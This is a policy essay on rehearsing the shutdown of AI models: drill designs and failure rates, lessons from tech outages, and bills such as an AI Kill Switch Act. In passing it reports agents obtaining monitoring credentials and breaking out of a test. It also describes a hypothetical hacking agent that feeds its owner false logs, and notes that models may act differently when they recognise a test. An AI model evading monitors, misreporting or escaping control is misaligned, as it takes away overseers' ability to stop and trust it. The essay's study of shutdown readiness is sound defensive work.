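| Exercise | What it can show | Runs a year | Highest failure rate still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Who may order a stop, and at what threshold | 4 | None, since nobody acts |
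| Unannounced page with a planted signal | Whether someone answers and pauses the test in time | 52 | About 6% |
| Search for planted copies, stopping nothing | Whether the register is complete | 12 | 22% |
| Live stop of one type of test | Whether the halting tool works | 12 | 22% |
| Live partial shutdown, such as one model in one data centre | Whether the steps fit together | 4 | 53% |
| Live shutdown of a whole model family | Whether anyone can do it at all | 1 | 95% |

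After a year without a failure, the company could claim that its staff respond properly to at least 94 per cent of pages of the kind it had tested. It could not make a similar claim about shutting down a model family, because showing 90 per cent reliability would take 29 shutdowns without a failure, or 29 years at one a year. The annual shutdown is still worth holding because it exposes handover faults that the smaller drills miss.

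AI developers have an advantage over oil rig owners because most of their drills are cheap and put nobody in danger. They can therefore practise almost as often as hospitals practise resuscitation. If 13 people share the on-call rota, a weekly fake alert reaches each of them only four times a year, which shouldn't wear anyone out. The company must vary the alerts, or staff will learn to recognise the drill.

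### Lessons from software companies and banks

Large software companies have run similar drills for years. Google has run annual disaster tests since the 2000s, in which engineers disable real systems to see what else fails. Facebook runs "storm" drills that take a data centre or a whole region offline.

On 4 October 2021 a routine maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The company's engineers wrote afterwards that they had never run a storm drill in which the whole network connecting the data centres went down. The outage also disabled many of the internal tools they needed to repair it, and security at the data centres slowed the people who went there. Earlier drills did help the recovery, because the engineers had practised bringing services back without overloading them.

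An AI developer's shutdown tool could fail in the same way if it runs on the systems it is supposed to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At least one drill a year should therefore begin with the usual tool unavailable.

The Facebook outage is also a reason to build a powerful shutdown tool carefully. Facebook had software that should have blocked the command that caused the outage, but a bug let it through. A single command that can stop every copy of a model could cause a similar accident, and it would be a target for attackers.

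Narrower switches reduce that risk. When a faulty policy change crashed much of Google Cloud on 12 June 2025, the code at fault already had a "red button", a switch for turning off that one function. According to Google, engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had applied the switch everywhere within 40. Google Cloud's largest region still took nearly three hours to recover, because so many servers restarted at once that they overloaded a shared database. Salesforce's MuleSoft now sells a switch for AI agents that, according to Axios, can halt one request, one agent or a customer's entire account. The company says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, which a buyer could test.

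European banks provide a model of compulsory testing. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the more important financial firms to undergo a simulated cyberattack at least every three years. The testers attack live systems, and the staff defending the firm do not know about the test. The largest banks must hire outside testers, while others may use their own staff for some of the tests. Banks cannot tolerate much downtime either, so their experience weakens the argument that live testing is too risky for AI companies.

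### Copies beyond the developer's control

The drill of model X was easier than a real emergency might be because the company controlled nearly every copy and had no customers to upset. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control: monitoring it, cutting off credentials, shutting down the model, closing the data centre, disconnecting the data centre from the network, and cutting its electricity. Developers can rehearse the milder responses by themselves, but most of the more drastic ones need other people.

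Withdrawing a model in a live drill would disrupt customers who have built their work around it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for losing an AI service. A developer could test those plans with customers who agree beforehand, switching them to an older model for an hour on an unannounced day. Hospitals and power companies should rehearse with a backup already running.

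Shutdown is harder to drill when a model runs on partners' clouds. A full test of withdrawing Anthropic's Fable, for example, would need Amazon, Google and Microsoft to take part, which contracts could require. Otherwise the developer and its partners may each assume that somebody else will act, as the managers of the platforms around Piper Alpha did.

A developer has no technical control over some copies of its model. Colgan and colleagues imagine such a case, in which a company licenses a model for private use, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends its owner false logs, so the owner's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A drill could include a monitoring screen that falsely shows everything is normal, to see whether anyone on the response team checks it against another source.

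Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them from everyone who has downloaded them. It could still practice withdrawing its own hosted version, but it should not describe that as a shutdown.

Cutting the electricity is a poor substitute. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and lawfully. If the companies refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost the grid. A company that owns its building can at least rehearse switching off the grid supply and the generators together.

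Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Somani and colleagues warn, so a model's compliance in a drill is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real shutdown.

### What the rules ask for

Most current and proposed rules ask companies to have or describe a capability, but not to demonstrate it. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report such incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, also asks for a written safety framework and reports of serious incidents. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 went further by promising readiness exercises, but a company can change its own policy at any time.

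In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after a serious incident and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day.

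Lieu argues that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," but the bill does not require a drill. The government would verify a shutdown, by audit or inspection, only after ordering one, so the first outside test of a company's ability would be the emergency itself. The bill tells the department to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and a drill would fit well in them. The department might also be able to require one through its rules, since a company can hardly show that it maintains an ability it never tests.

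The bill's definition of an incident also has a gap, because it excludes events that take place in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the Hugging Face intrusion, when nobody outside the two companies knew about it. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out. A government lawyer could argue that the break-in itself was not part of the test, but it would be better to settle that question before an emergency.

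Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu wanted shutdown powers passed before the new Congress takes over. Other proposals would put outsiders closer to the work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.
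- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to check it.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also use independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the power to order a halt would exist more than a year before most of the rules that might show whether companies can carry one out.

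### Who should run the drill and who should see the results

The developer's own staff should act as controllers, because they know the systems and can stop an exercise that goes wrong. An outsider should do everything that affects the score, including drawing the date and scenario, holding the sealed list, checking for surviving copies and deciding which corrections the developer must make.

Suitable outsiders may soon be available. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), writing to the Senate with other groups, says that companies have not been fully transparent about losses of control, and that audits must be mandatory and independent. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. It would be better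 for developers to pay a fee to the regulator, which would assign the auditors and move them between companies. Government evaluators working inside a company could also do the job, but after a year there they might find it harder to keep a drill's date secret or to give their colleagues a failing grade.

Companies can reasonably object that an outsider with a list of every copy of a secret model is a security risk. But the evaluator does not need the weights and could work in the company's offices on its equipment. The list of planted copies is useless to a thief once the controller has removed those copies.

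The full after-action report should go to the company's board, its regulator and any partner whose systems failed. The public needs much less. A company could publish one page a year for each exercise, giving:

- the date, and how much notice the staff had;
- the time the company had promised and the time it took;
- how many copies the controller planted and how many the team missed;
- how many corrections are overdue.

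Even this could help an attacker, who would learn how long a stolen or runaway model might keep running. Future models could also learn this if the page ended up in their training data. The company could reduce the danger by fixing the worst faults before publishing. OpenAI has already published a more revealing account of its July response, down to the minute, so it evidently thought the benefits outweighed the risk.

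Under the AI Kill Switch Act, non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. The exemption would protect companies from unwanted disclosure, but it would also let them withhold poor results from the public. Congress could exclude the one-page summary from this exemption.

The bill is more helpful on penalties. A technical defect would not be a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, so the company could run a hard drill and report the faults without inviting a fine. Some managers would be tempted to record the discovery late, but an outside evaluator's report would establish the date.
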